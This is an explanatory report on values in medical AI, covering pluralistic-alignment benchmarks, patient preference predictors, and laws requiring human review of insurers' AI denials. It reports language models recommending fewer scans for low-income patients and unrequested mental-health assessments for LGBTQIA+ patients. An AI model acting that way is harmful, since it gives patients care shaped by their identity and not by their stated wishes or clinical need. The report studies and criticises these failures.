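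*Preferences and challenges regarding medical decision-making among patients with a migration background* reports that some religious participants in Belgian focus groups rejected abortion, and a few also rejected prenatal tests for genetic disease. Many opposed stopping life support. But others with a strong belief in fate were less inclined to exhaust every treatment, and thought early cancer detection could make no difference.

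### Three ways to respond to disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could reflect such disagreement. Suppose someone asks whether a family may keep a terminal diagnosis from a patient.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. People can reasonably disagree about whether to accept a transfusion, but not about whether blood carries oxygen. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include too many, the model will present a fringe belief as equal to a well-supported one.

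Under steerable pluralism, the model takes a stated view and answers consistently with it. A Jehovah's Witness who asks how to prepare for surgery without a transfusion should get a plan for that, not an argument for accepting blood. Steering by broad categories is risky because an instruction to answer "as a Muslim would" can produce a stereotype.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 60% of people in a country think the patient should be told a diagnosis first, the model should give that answer 60% of the time. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested failed this standard because they gave nearly identical answers where physicians disagreed. Meeting it would help researchers simulate surveys, but it would be a strange way to advise a patient, because a woman who wants to know her diagnosis would have a 40% chance of getting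 advice that suits somebody else.

The developer must also choose the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whether they mean everyone, one country or a smaller group, since a model can match a national average while misrepresenting a minority.

Steerable pluralism comes closest to shared decision-making when a patient knows what she wants, while Overton pluralism is more useful when she is still deciding.

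### VITAL and the methods built on it

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built VITAL, the largest health test of all three aims, from existing collections of moral dilemmas, surveys and opinion polls. Of its 18,846 items, 1,649 test Overton pluralism, 15,340 test steerable pluralism and 1,857 test distributional pluralism. One Overton item is "Abstain from vaccination", and a good answer to it should cover health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.

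A language model selected VITAL's items using a broad definition of health. People checked a tenth of the items and judged 80% of those to be about health, but doubted others, such as "Spanking my children". One of the largest clusters of items concerns sacrificing one life to save several. VITAL therefore tests opinions on health-related controversies more than bedside decisions, and only in English.

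A second program scores Overton pluralism by checking, for each listed value, whether any sentence in the answer expresses it. Without special instructions, the eight models, all now old, covered 19% to 39% of the values, or about one to three of the roughly seven listed per item. Asking for a range of views raised the score for seven of the eight. Having the main model summarise comments from six smaller models trained on different communities' views usually lowered it.

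Two later methods tried to do better. Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, had a model invent six characters for each situation, such as a "Public Health Steward" devoted to collective wellbeing, and then combine their comments. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, started from a list of 31 values, including karma, honour and Confucianism, and picked the six most relevant to each situation. For each value they changed the model's internal state as it wrote, using

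new state = *h* + *λv*,

where *h* is the original state, *v* is a direction associated with the value and *λ* is the strength of the push. A main model then combined the six resulting comments. The table shows the percentage of values covered.

| Main model | No special instruction | Asked for a range of views | Invented characters | Internal steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
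| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

Both papers' main comparisons omit the simple request for a range of views, which makes their methods look stronger. Invented characters beat the simple request on only three of the seven models, and on one of those by less than a point. Internal steering beat it on all seven, but on five by only two or three points.

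Even those gains may not mean fairer answers. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher, because each extra sentence is another chance to mention a value. A model can also mention a religious objection briefly and then argue against it at length.

Zhong and colleagues report accuracies of 58% to 67% for most models on steerable pluralism. The items offered an average of 2.3 options, so random guessing would score more than 40%. Shetty and colleagues tested distributional pluralism and found that training on human preferences made answers less varied in seven of the eight models. This may partly explain the uniform answers that Chandak and colleagues found.

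### Language, country and unspoken customs

Some tests ask the same medical question in different languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one study, by Xu and Hu, two models rated depression as less severe and gave more stigmatising answers when prompted in Chinese than in English. The patient is just as ill in either language, so the difference is hard to defend as cultural sensitivity.

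In other cases, the answer should change with the patient's country. Countries recommend different schedules for bowel-cancer screening, and another study in the review found that ChatGPT did not reliably give the right one for the country in question. The patient's language may not reveal her country, since a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Mexico.

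Tests can reflect one country's norms. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) examined Myna Bolo, a chatbot that an Indian charity built to answer questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They gave it 330 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The chatbot answered 244, and HealthBench's automatic grader gave it consistently low scores.

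Myna Bolo lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with health. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla, but the criteria required a list from the US market. When asked about a period two weeks late, it suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", but the criteria required it to recommend a test if the user was sexually active. Where sex before marriage is taboo, the chatbot's wording lets a woman get the same advice without admitting that she has had sex.

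Another of their examples is less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, crying every day and unable to sleep. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to the doctor, and lost marks for not mentioning antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reply that these drugs may require a prescription in India and that the chatbot was designed not to suggest medication. But antidepressants need a prescription in the United States too, so the disagreement is about how cautious a chatbot should be rather than about culture. Two of the paper's authors judged the answers, and the charity that built the chatbot helped check their conclusions.

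Patients seldom state their customs, so *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer them. The researchers created 60 fictional people, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each person accepted some of their culture's values and rejected others, so two people from the same culture might differ on deferring to elders. Each person's views appeared only indirectly, in 18 earlier conversations with an AI assistant. The researchers gave each model 52 real health questions and checked whether its advice suited the person. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

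| What GPT-5.2 knew about the person | Suited customs the person follows | Suited the person's wish to avoid a custom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations, with a prompt to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| An explicit list of the person's customs | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The right-hand column is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 can avoid stereotypes, because it scored almost as well when it knew nothing about the person. For example, advice that never mentions elders suits someone who doesn't want elders involved. The left-hand column is more informative, and the last row shows that failing to notice cues is only part of the problem. The other four models also did poorly on customs that people follow, and none scored above 27% even when given the list.

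The exact percentages are less reliable. GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier conversations and the marking checklists, and also graded the answers, including its own. It agreed with one human marker only 64% of the time and with another only 62%. Some customs may also be barely relevant to a particular question, although the researchers tried to choose questions to which nearly all the customs applied.

Tests of this kind are starting to include more serious decisions. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates longer conversations in East and Southeast Asia, including ones about life support, organ donation and palliative care where family, clinicians and religious beliefs conflict.

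### Guessing values from identity

A model that learns to account for culture may start inferring what patients want from their backgrounds. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* avoided this problem by changing a patient's stated wishes but not her identity. In a 2025 study described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues instead gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds, without changing the clinical details. Nine language models then produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

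The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones.

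A patient's circumstances can be medically relevant, as when a homeless man with diabetes may have nowhere to keep insulin cold. But according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the differences Omar and colleagues found did not match what doctors would recommend. A gay man with a sprained ankle has said nothing about his mood. Even if depression is more common among gay men, that is a poor reason to send him for an assessment he didn't ask for.

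The income result connects two problems with medical AI's goals, cost saving and neglect of patients' values. Nobody told the models to save money or asked the patients what they wanted, yet the models offered poorer patients fewer scans, as an insurer with a savings target might. The models may have learned this pattern from records of what poorer patients could afford, or they may have treated low income as a sign that a patient would not want the expense.

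Changing the prompt helped only partly, reducing bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. The researchers call their results a snapshot, and newer models may behave differently. Chinese models show bias too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three of them and found that their answers varied with sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

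Religion has had less of this testing than race or language. A useful experiment could give a model four versions of the same case, in which a patient is bleeding. The first would not mention religion, the second would say she is a Jehovah's Witness, the third would add that she refuses blood, and the fourth would instead add that she accepts it. The model should follow her stated wishes in the last two versions. If it is told only that she is a Witness, it should ask her, or look for an advance directive if she is unconscious. If it withheld blood only because she is a Witness, she might die without a transfusion she would have accepted.

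### Should a model adapt to culture?

A model that gave the same advice whatever the patient's background would do perfectly on one kind of current test and badly on another. Some researchers add a patient's ethnicity or other background to a question and count any change in the answer as bias. Varadarajan and colleagues add signs of a patient's customs and count a failure to adapt as incompetence.

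Professionals disagree as well. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a medical answer should stay the same in every language or reflect the culture of the language used. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country said it should reflect the culture. Among medical professionals, 57% said so in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Respondents had to pick one side, and the question did not separate what a model says from how it says it, so neither option fit a doctor who would explain a cancer diagnosis more gently to some families but never change the drug.

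Language models were a poor guide to these opinions. Eleven models asked to answer as medical professionals favoured consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for real professionals. A developer who relied on simulated doctors would wrongly conclude that the profession was close to a consensus.

Supporters of adaptation are right that a model that ignores culture still suits some patients better than others, for example by always addressing the patient alone or assuming she can pay a US price. But a culture's typical preference is weak evidence about any one member. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reviews research on patients with severe brain injuries. In one survey, people imagined deciding for a patient in a vegetative state, and Catholics and Evangelical Protestants had about four times the odds of choosing more life-sustaining treatment as people with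 no religion. Yet in a study of actual patients, life support was stopped more often for Christians than for non-religious patients (66% versus 56%). A model that learned from the survey would have predicted the opposite.

If 70% of patients in a community want their family to hear a serious diagnosis first, a model that assumes this of everyone will be wrong about the other 30%, and one that assumes the opposite will be wrong about the 70%. Asking each patient takes one question and gets most of them right. It also avoids telling relatives a diagnosis that the patient wanted to keep from them, which can't be undone. Culture is still useful for deciding what to ask and how to phrase it, but it should not change what the model says about which treatments work. A model can respect a patient's wish to use herbal medicine without telling her that a herb will cure malaria.

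Asking the patient may conflict less than it seems to with the views of people who put the family before the individual. Allen and colleagues cite the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that Westerners are individualists in theory but in practice usually decide with relatives and friends, as people elsewhere do. A woman who says she wants her son to handle everything is exercising her autonomy, and a doctor who insists on telling her each test result is overriding it.

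The decision is harder when a family asks the doctor to keep a diagnosis from a patient who has not said whether she wants to know. Her relatives may know that she would rather not be told, or they may be trying to avoid their own distress. Asking her whether she wants to hear bad news can give the news away. Asking how much she wants to know and whom she wants involved is easier before the test, when there is no result to hide. Even then, a patient who has always deferred to her family may give the answer they expect.

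*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) includes a prompt in which a patient doubts the treatment her doctor prescribed, and her family tells her that questioning doctors is inappropriate. Telling her to trust her own judgement may damage relationships she depends on, while telling her to obey may leave a bad prescription unchallenged. The model could instead suggest polite questions for the doctor, or a second opinion that her family might accept. That would respect the custom without making her treatment depend on it, though a family that objects to any questioning would still say the model had taken her side.

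## Surveys and comparisons: how well people know what patients want

Doctors can't ask a patient what she wants when she is unconscious or has advanced dementia. If she left no instructions that fit the situation, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide for her. In most US states, the surrogate's job is to make the choice she would have made. Judging AI that predicts patients' wishes requires knowing how often surrogates get them right, because software that is wrong a third of the time may still be at least as accurate as a surrogate.

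### Relatives and doctors

To test surrogates, researchers ask patients about imaginary cases. For example, they ask a patient to suppose that a major stroke has left her in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. They ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

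It is fairer to compare surrogates with a stranger who knows only what most people want than with a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Another study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs about stroke treatment. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates recognised only one of the five patients who would have refused.

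Talking about the patient's wishes doesn't help surrogates predict them. According to *I Wish I Knew*, these talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, so the talks may add confidence without adding accuracy. A more structured conversation may work better. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates who listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher made better predictions than those who did not. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates tried to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and that some errors may come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

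Doctors seem to predict patients' preferences less accurately than relatives and other surrogates do, according to several studies cited by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Medical records can be unreliable too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in the record agreed with patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. These patients could say what they wanted, but someone had failed to ask them or to record their answers. A model that learned patients' wishes from those orders would be wrong about most of these patients.

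Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A daughter who remembers exactly what her mother said two years ago could therefore be wrong about what her mother would want today, and so could software that relies on old statements.

### Doctors' beliefs and regional spending

Even patients who can speak for themselves may get the care their doctor believes in. In 2014, traditional Medicare spent nearly twice as much per person in some parts of the United States as in others, after adjusting for prices. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) examined whether patients' wishes or doctors' beliefs explained such differences. It compared surveys of 985 physicians and 1,516 Medicare patients in 74 regions with Medicare's spending there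 on people in their last two years of life.

The physicians said how they would treat particular patients. One patient was 85 and had heart failure so severe that he had symptoms at rest. He was already taking the most medication he could, and a procedure to restore blood flow was not an option. Guidelines called for keeping him comfortable and discussing palliative care, but fewer than half of the physicians said they would usually discuss it.

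Cutler and colleagues labeled 24% of physicians "cowboys" because they consistently recommended more intensive treatment than guidelines supported, and 37% "comforters" because they would usually discuss palliative care. The shares of cowboys and comforters in a region, together with how often its physicians scheduled routine visits, explained about 60% of the regional variation in end-of-life spending. Patients' own preferences, such as whether they would want a breathing machine to live another week or month, explained much less.

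From these results, the researchers estimated that 35% of end-of-life spending and 12% of Medicare spending overall reflected physicians' beliefs unsupported by patients' preferences or clinical evidence. Money did not seem to be the main reason. Only 9% of the physicians reported making recent decisions purely for financial reasons, though people may be reluctant to admit this in a survey.

The surveys date from the mid-2000s and covered an average of about 20 patients per region. The researchers could not match these patients with their own doctors. If patients' answers were a noisier measure than doctors' answers, the study would understate the role of patients' preferences. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams followed people who moved between regions and attributed about half of the regional differences in spending to patients. The two results are compatible, because the half attributed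 to patients reflects their health as well as their preferences.

Regional averages suggest a problem with training AI on past treatment decisions. A system that learned to copy local practice would recommend a pacemaker in a region with many cowboys and a talk about palliative care in a region with many comforters, even if patients in both places wanted the same thing. The averages can't show how often a doctor overrode a particular patient's wishes.

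### Predicting a patient's wishes from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. The rule, based on opinion surveys of Americans, predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, about the same as surrogates, who were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers had to leave out.

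In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they would first survey a large number of people about their age, sex, education, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various imagined situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which wishes. When a patient could no longer decide, her doctor would enter her details and get an estimated probability that she would want a treatment.

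Suppose 90% of people like her would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had severe dementia. A prediction that she would refuse then has a 90% chance of being right. If only 55% would refuse, the prediction is barely better than a coin toss, and her doctor should give it almost no weight. In both cases the prediction is wrong for patients who want something unusual for people like them, and a relative may be the only one who knows that a patient is an exception.

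*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first predictor of patients' preferences built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information probably found in a health record, and a third also used more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how divided the participants were, because if 65% of them wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would be 65% accurate.

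### A predictor trained on one person

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed further training an existing language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, interviews and, if she agreed, social media posts. The model would predict her choice and give reasons that her family could check. For example, it might cite an old email in which she said she would never want to be kept alive if she couldn't communicate.

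The proposal still lacked a finished prototype in April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Simpler experiments give some idea of how well language models can predict patients' choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of a cancer patient's choices between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost, then asked it to predict others. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time after seeing 28 choices, but only 53% after seeing five. It did better in a test on kidney transplants, described in Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, with 75.5% accuracy after one earlier choice and 80.0% after five.

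Both tests used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from patterns in real patients' answers. Real people may be less predictable, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may do better.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a system built on GPT-4o with fifteen adults in Singapore. Participants told the system which activities and goals mattered most to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five imagined illnesses and chose whether they would want resuscitation, before seeing the system's recommendations.

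The participants said they agreed with the system in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the system's reasons. The system matched their original choice in 56 cases (75%), which is the fairer figure to compare with surrogates' accuracy. The participants may have changed their minds because they thought the choice through more carefully, or because they deferred to a fluent explanation. An unconscious patient can't reconsider her choice or object to the system's reasoning.

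Testing a predictor on the patients it is meant for is harder still, because they can't confirm the prediction. Earp and colleagues point out that those who recover may no longer want what they wanted before the illness. Researchers could instead compare predictions with the wishes of people who are about to lose the ability to decide. But *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that 18 years after the original proposal, no clinic had adopted any predictor.

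### A correct prediction is not a choice

Critics object that even when a predictor is right about what a patient wants, it does not respect her autonomy, because she did not make the decision. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the objection to predictors like Rid and Wendler's that a decision about a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, regardless of what other people of her age, race or income tend to want.

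A personalised predictor partly answers this objection because it uses what she said and wrote. Starke and Jox doubted that a language model could understand her reasons, and warned that it might reproduce the most common views in its original training data instead. (They later helped build the Swiss predictor, which used other methods.) Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows his reasons. They think developers can adjust how strongly a model relies on the patient's own data, and that experiments will show how well this works.

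Their most convincing reply is that the predictor should be compared with current practice, in which a surrogate decides for a patient who can't. The surrogate's decision isn't the patient's own choice either, and it is often a wrong guess about what she would want. This is a good argument for giving surrogates a prediction to consider, but a weaker one for letting the software decide, because some patients may care more about having their daughter decide than about which treatment she picks.

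Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. The patient would then have chosen to rely on the prediction, though not the particular treatment. But many people never write such instructions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* instead proposes using digital tools to help people make these decisions while they still can. Earp and colleagues mention a compromise in which the predictor drafts the instructions and the person corrects them. A draft that someone has read carefully and approved is much closer to a choice than a prediction is. But the nine reversals in Singapore suggest that some people would approve whatever the software wrote.

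*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of predictors. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Interviewees commonly thought that surrogates should control how decisions are made, even where the patient might have preferred otherwise. They also worried that predictors might be biased against minority groups, or that institutions might use them to deny expensive care. For example, if a model gave a 60% chance that a patient would refuse intensive care, a payer could cite that figure to deny coverage and present the saving as respect for her wishes.

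### What doctors, the public and developers say

Many doctors worry that insurers' AI is reducing care. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*, 74% said insurers' denials had risen over the past several years, and 60% were concerned that AI might be making this worse. In the previous survey, 61% were concerned, according to the AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*.

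These answers are good evidence of distrust but weak evidence that AI causes denials, because a doctor sees the refusal but usually can't tell whether software contributed to it. The AMA also represents doctors, who lose time and income when insurers refuse treatment. KFF Health News made the result sound stronger than it was by reporting that 61% of physicians "think" AI is increasing denials, rather than that they are concerned about it.

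Insurers say they have cut prior authorizations by 11% since pledging in 2025 to reform the process. That could be true even if denials are rising, because an insurer can review fewer treatments and refuse a larger share of the requests it still receives.

Doctors know more about what happens in their own clinics. *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026) reports that in the same AMA survey, 93% of doctors said prior authorization at least sometimes delays care, and 82% said it at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment. Only 24% said appropriately qualified clinicians consistently review denials. But "at least sometimes" could mean one patient a year or one a day, so the survey can't show how many patients go without treatment.

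The public dislikes prior authorization too. In a July 2025 KFF poll, nearly three-quarters of respondents called it a major problem. The question covered the whole process, with or without AI. It didn't measure whether people would pay higher premiums to get rid of prior authorization, or how they would weigh the delays against the useless treatments it prevents.

Interviews are better suited to finding out what people want AI to achieve. In interviews with 11 clinicians who used AI and 10 developers, researchers found no shared view of what AI should optimise. Developers prioritised the efficiency of the whole system, such as treating more patients and making fewer errors. Clinicians also stressed the relationship between doctor and patient. Twenty-one interviews can't show how common these views are. A developer's values may also have little effect on a product if the hospital buying it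 judges it only by patients treated per hour.

Cutler and colleagues learned more from their survey because they asked doctors what they would do for a particular patient, and earlier research had found that such answers predict what doctors do in practice. Researchers could similarly describe two versions of a product to developers, one that shortens each visit by three minutes and one that uses those minutes to ask what the patient wants, and ask which version their company would release.

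## Evaluating remedies: disclosure, human review and payment rules

Developers may know which of two products their company would rather release, but a hospital that buys one usually can't tell whose interests it favours. One remedy is to make the seller disclose this.

### Labels for values

In early 2026 a group led by Isaac Kohane that included the law professor Susan Wolf proposed such a disclosure in the journal NEJM AI. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the proposal as a labelling system to reveal a tool's values and priorities. The group calls the labels Values In the Model (VIM) and compares them to nutrition labels on food.

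The developer would fill in part of the label by stating whether the tool favors one side, for example by recommending more procedures for a hospital that earns a fee for each. The rest would come from testing the tool on cases where values conflict. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Fourteen language models disagreed about the case, as did clinicians, 47% of whom stressed her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent harm.

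Such cases have no correct answer, so the label would compare the tool's answers with those that groups of people gave to the same cases. It might show that the tool gives the same answer as most insurers in 80% of cases and as most patients in 55% (invented figures).

Labels would take a lot of work to fill in. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own advice 4 out of 5 on a heart case and 3 on a cancer case, and Basu concludes that each specialty needs its own label. With only one case per specialty, the difference may come from the cases themselves, so a reliable label would need many more cases. Covering 20 specialties with 50 cases each, for example, would take 1,000 usable cases. The physicians who checked Chandak and colleagues' cases kept 50 of 110 drafts, and at that rate they would have to read 2,200.

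The scheme would also need an organisation to run it, and its proposers concluded that no existing one has the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Palantir and Abridge, which sells AI scribes, among the supporters of the 2025 conference that worked on the testing framework. To be credible, a labelling body would need to be independent of companies whose products it might test.

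A label on a language model stops being reliable when the buyer changes the prompt. In the growth-hormone case, where GPT-4's advice changed with its assigned role, the boy's parents would have learned little from a label for GPT-4 alone. The label would have to describe the model together with the buyer's instructions, and it would expire when either changed. Once the test cases exist, retesting takes little effort because software can run them all overnight.

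A dishonest buyer could still test one prompt and use another. The label's proposers advise keeping logs of what the tool actually recommends, which would help auditors catch this. A Colorado law will require audit logs for insurers' AI from January 2027. The test cases also need to be replaced regularly, because developers may train later models on them.

The most useful line on a risk predictor's label would name the outcome it predicts. A label reading "Predicts next year's spending" would have warned hospitals about the care-management score's faulty proxy, if somebody there had realised why spending was the wrong measure. Disclosure can also reveal a deliberate financial goal, or default values that may not suit a patient. Disclosure alone doesn't correct any of these problems, and a patient whose insurer uses a cost-cutting tool can't choose a different one for her claim.

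Federal policy may be moving towards less disclosure. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a proposed regulation would drop some certification standards for health software, including standards on the transparency of AI data sources.

### Laws that require a human decision

Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions on each patient's circumstances since January 2024. According to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it can't end her coverage on the prediction alone. It must first reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If she appeals, the insurer has to prove that its decision was correct.

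The rule came too late for Gene Lokken, whose coverage ended in 2022. It also does not clearly forbid using nH Predict as UnitedHealth describes, where staff use the forecast to help decide when to reassess a patient. Insurers must consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, but the rule doesn't mention her own goals, such as climbing her own stairs, so insurers have to consider those only if someone wrote them down in her records.

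California's law, SB 1120, is stricter. Under the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part. Only a physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do so. Insurers must also let the state inspect their tools. Software can still approve requests. If a tool approves half of them immediately and sends the rest to a human, it is unclear whether the wait for human review counts as a delay.

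RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describes seven states' laws from 2026. The table adds California's law and one that Arizona passed in 2025.

| State | Start date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2025 | A licensed professional decides whether care is medically necessary |
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only licensed professionals may refuse care as unnecessary, and insurers report AI-aided denials every year |
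| Arizona | 30 June 2026 | A medical director reviews each request before the insurer refuses it |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for a refusal |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Insurers disclose their use of AI and consider each patient's history |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews refusals, and insurers check their tools' accuracy |
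| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each refusal |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Insurers publish approval and denial statistics and disclose their use of AI |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | A human reviews each decision to pay a claim at a lower billing code |

Arizona's original bill banned the use of AI to deny claims, according to the *State Legislative Update* (2025) from AMCP, a professional body for managed-care pharmacists. Legislators replaced the ban with a rule that the medical director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, so the law doesn't mention AI. The new wording may work better, because an insurer can't escape it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its software is too simple to be AI.

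Many patients fall outside state laws. Most workers insured through their jobs are in plans their employers fund, and KFF explains that federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Medicare also follows federal rules. Employer plans must give claims a "full and fair" review, but the government has not explained what this means for AI. The Department of Labor brought one relevant case, accusing a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging whether each patient's care was necessary. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

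The federal government may also try to override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order restricting state regulation of AI and creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state laws this way. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping states' general consumer protections.

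A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). State rules on how insurers use AI might survive if the final wording covered only development. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the executive order.

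Another House bill would strengthen human review. According to Skeete's summary in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a licensed professional would have to decide every denial that involves medical judgment and could not presume that the AI's output was valid. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

These laws will help patients only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions for the care-management programme corrected little of the score's bias, and Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

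In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of sudden breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which part of an X-ray the model had relied on did not reliably prevent this drop. Insurance reviewers do a different job, so they may defer to software more or less than these clinicians did. They also work for a company with a financial interest in the result.

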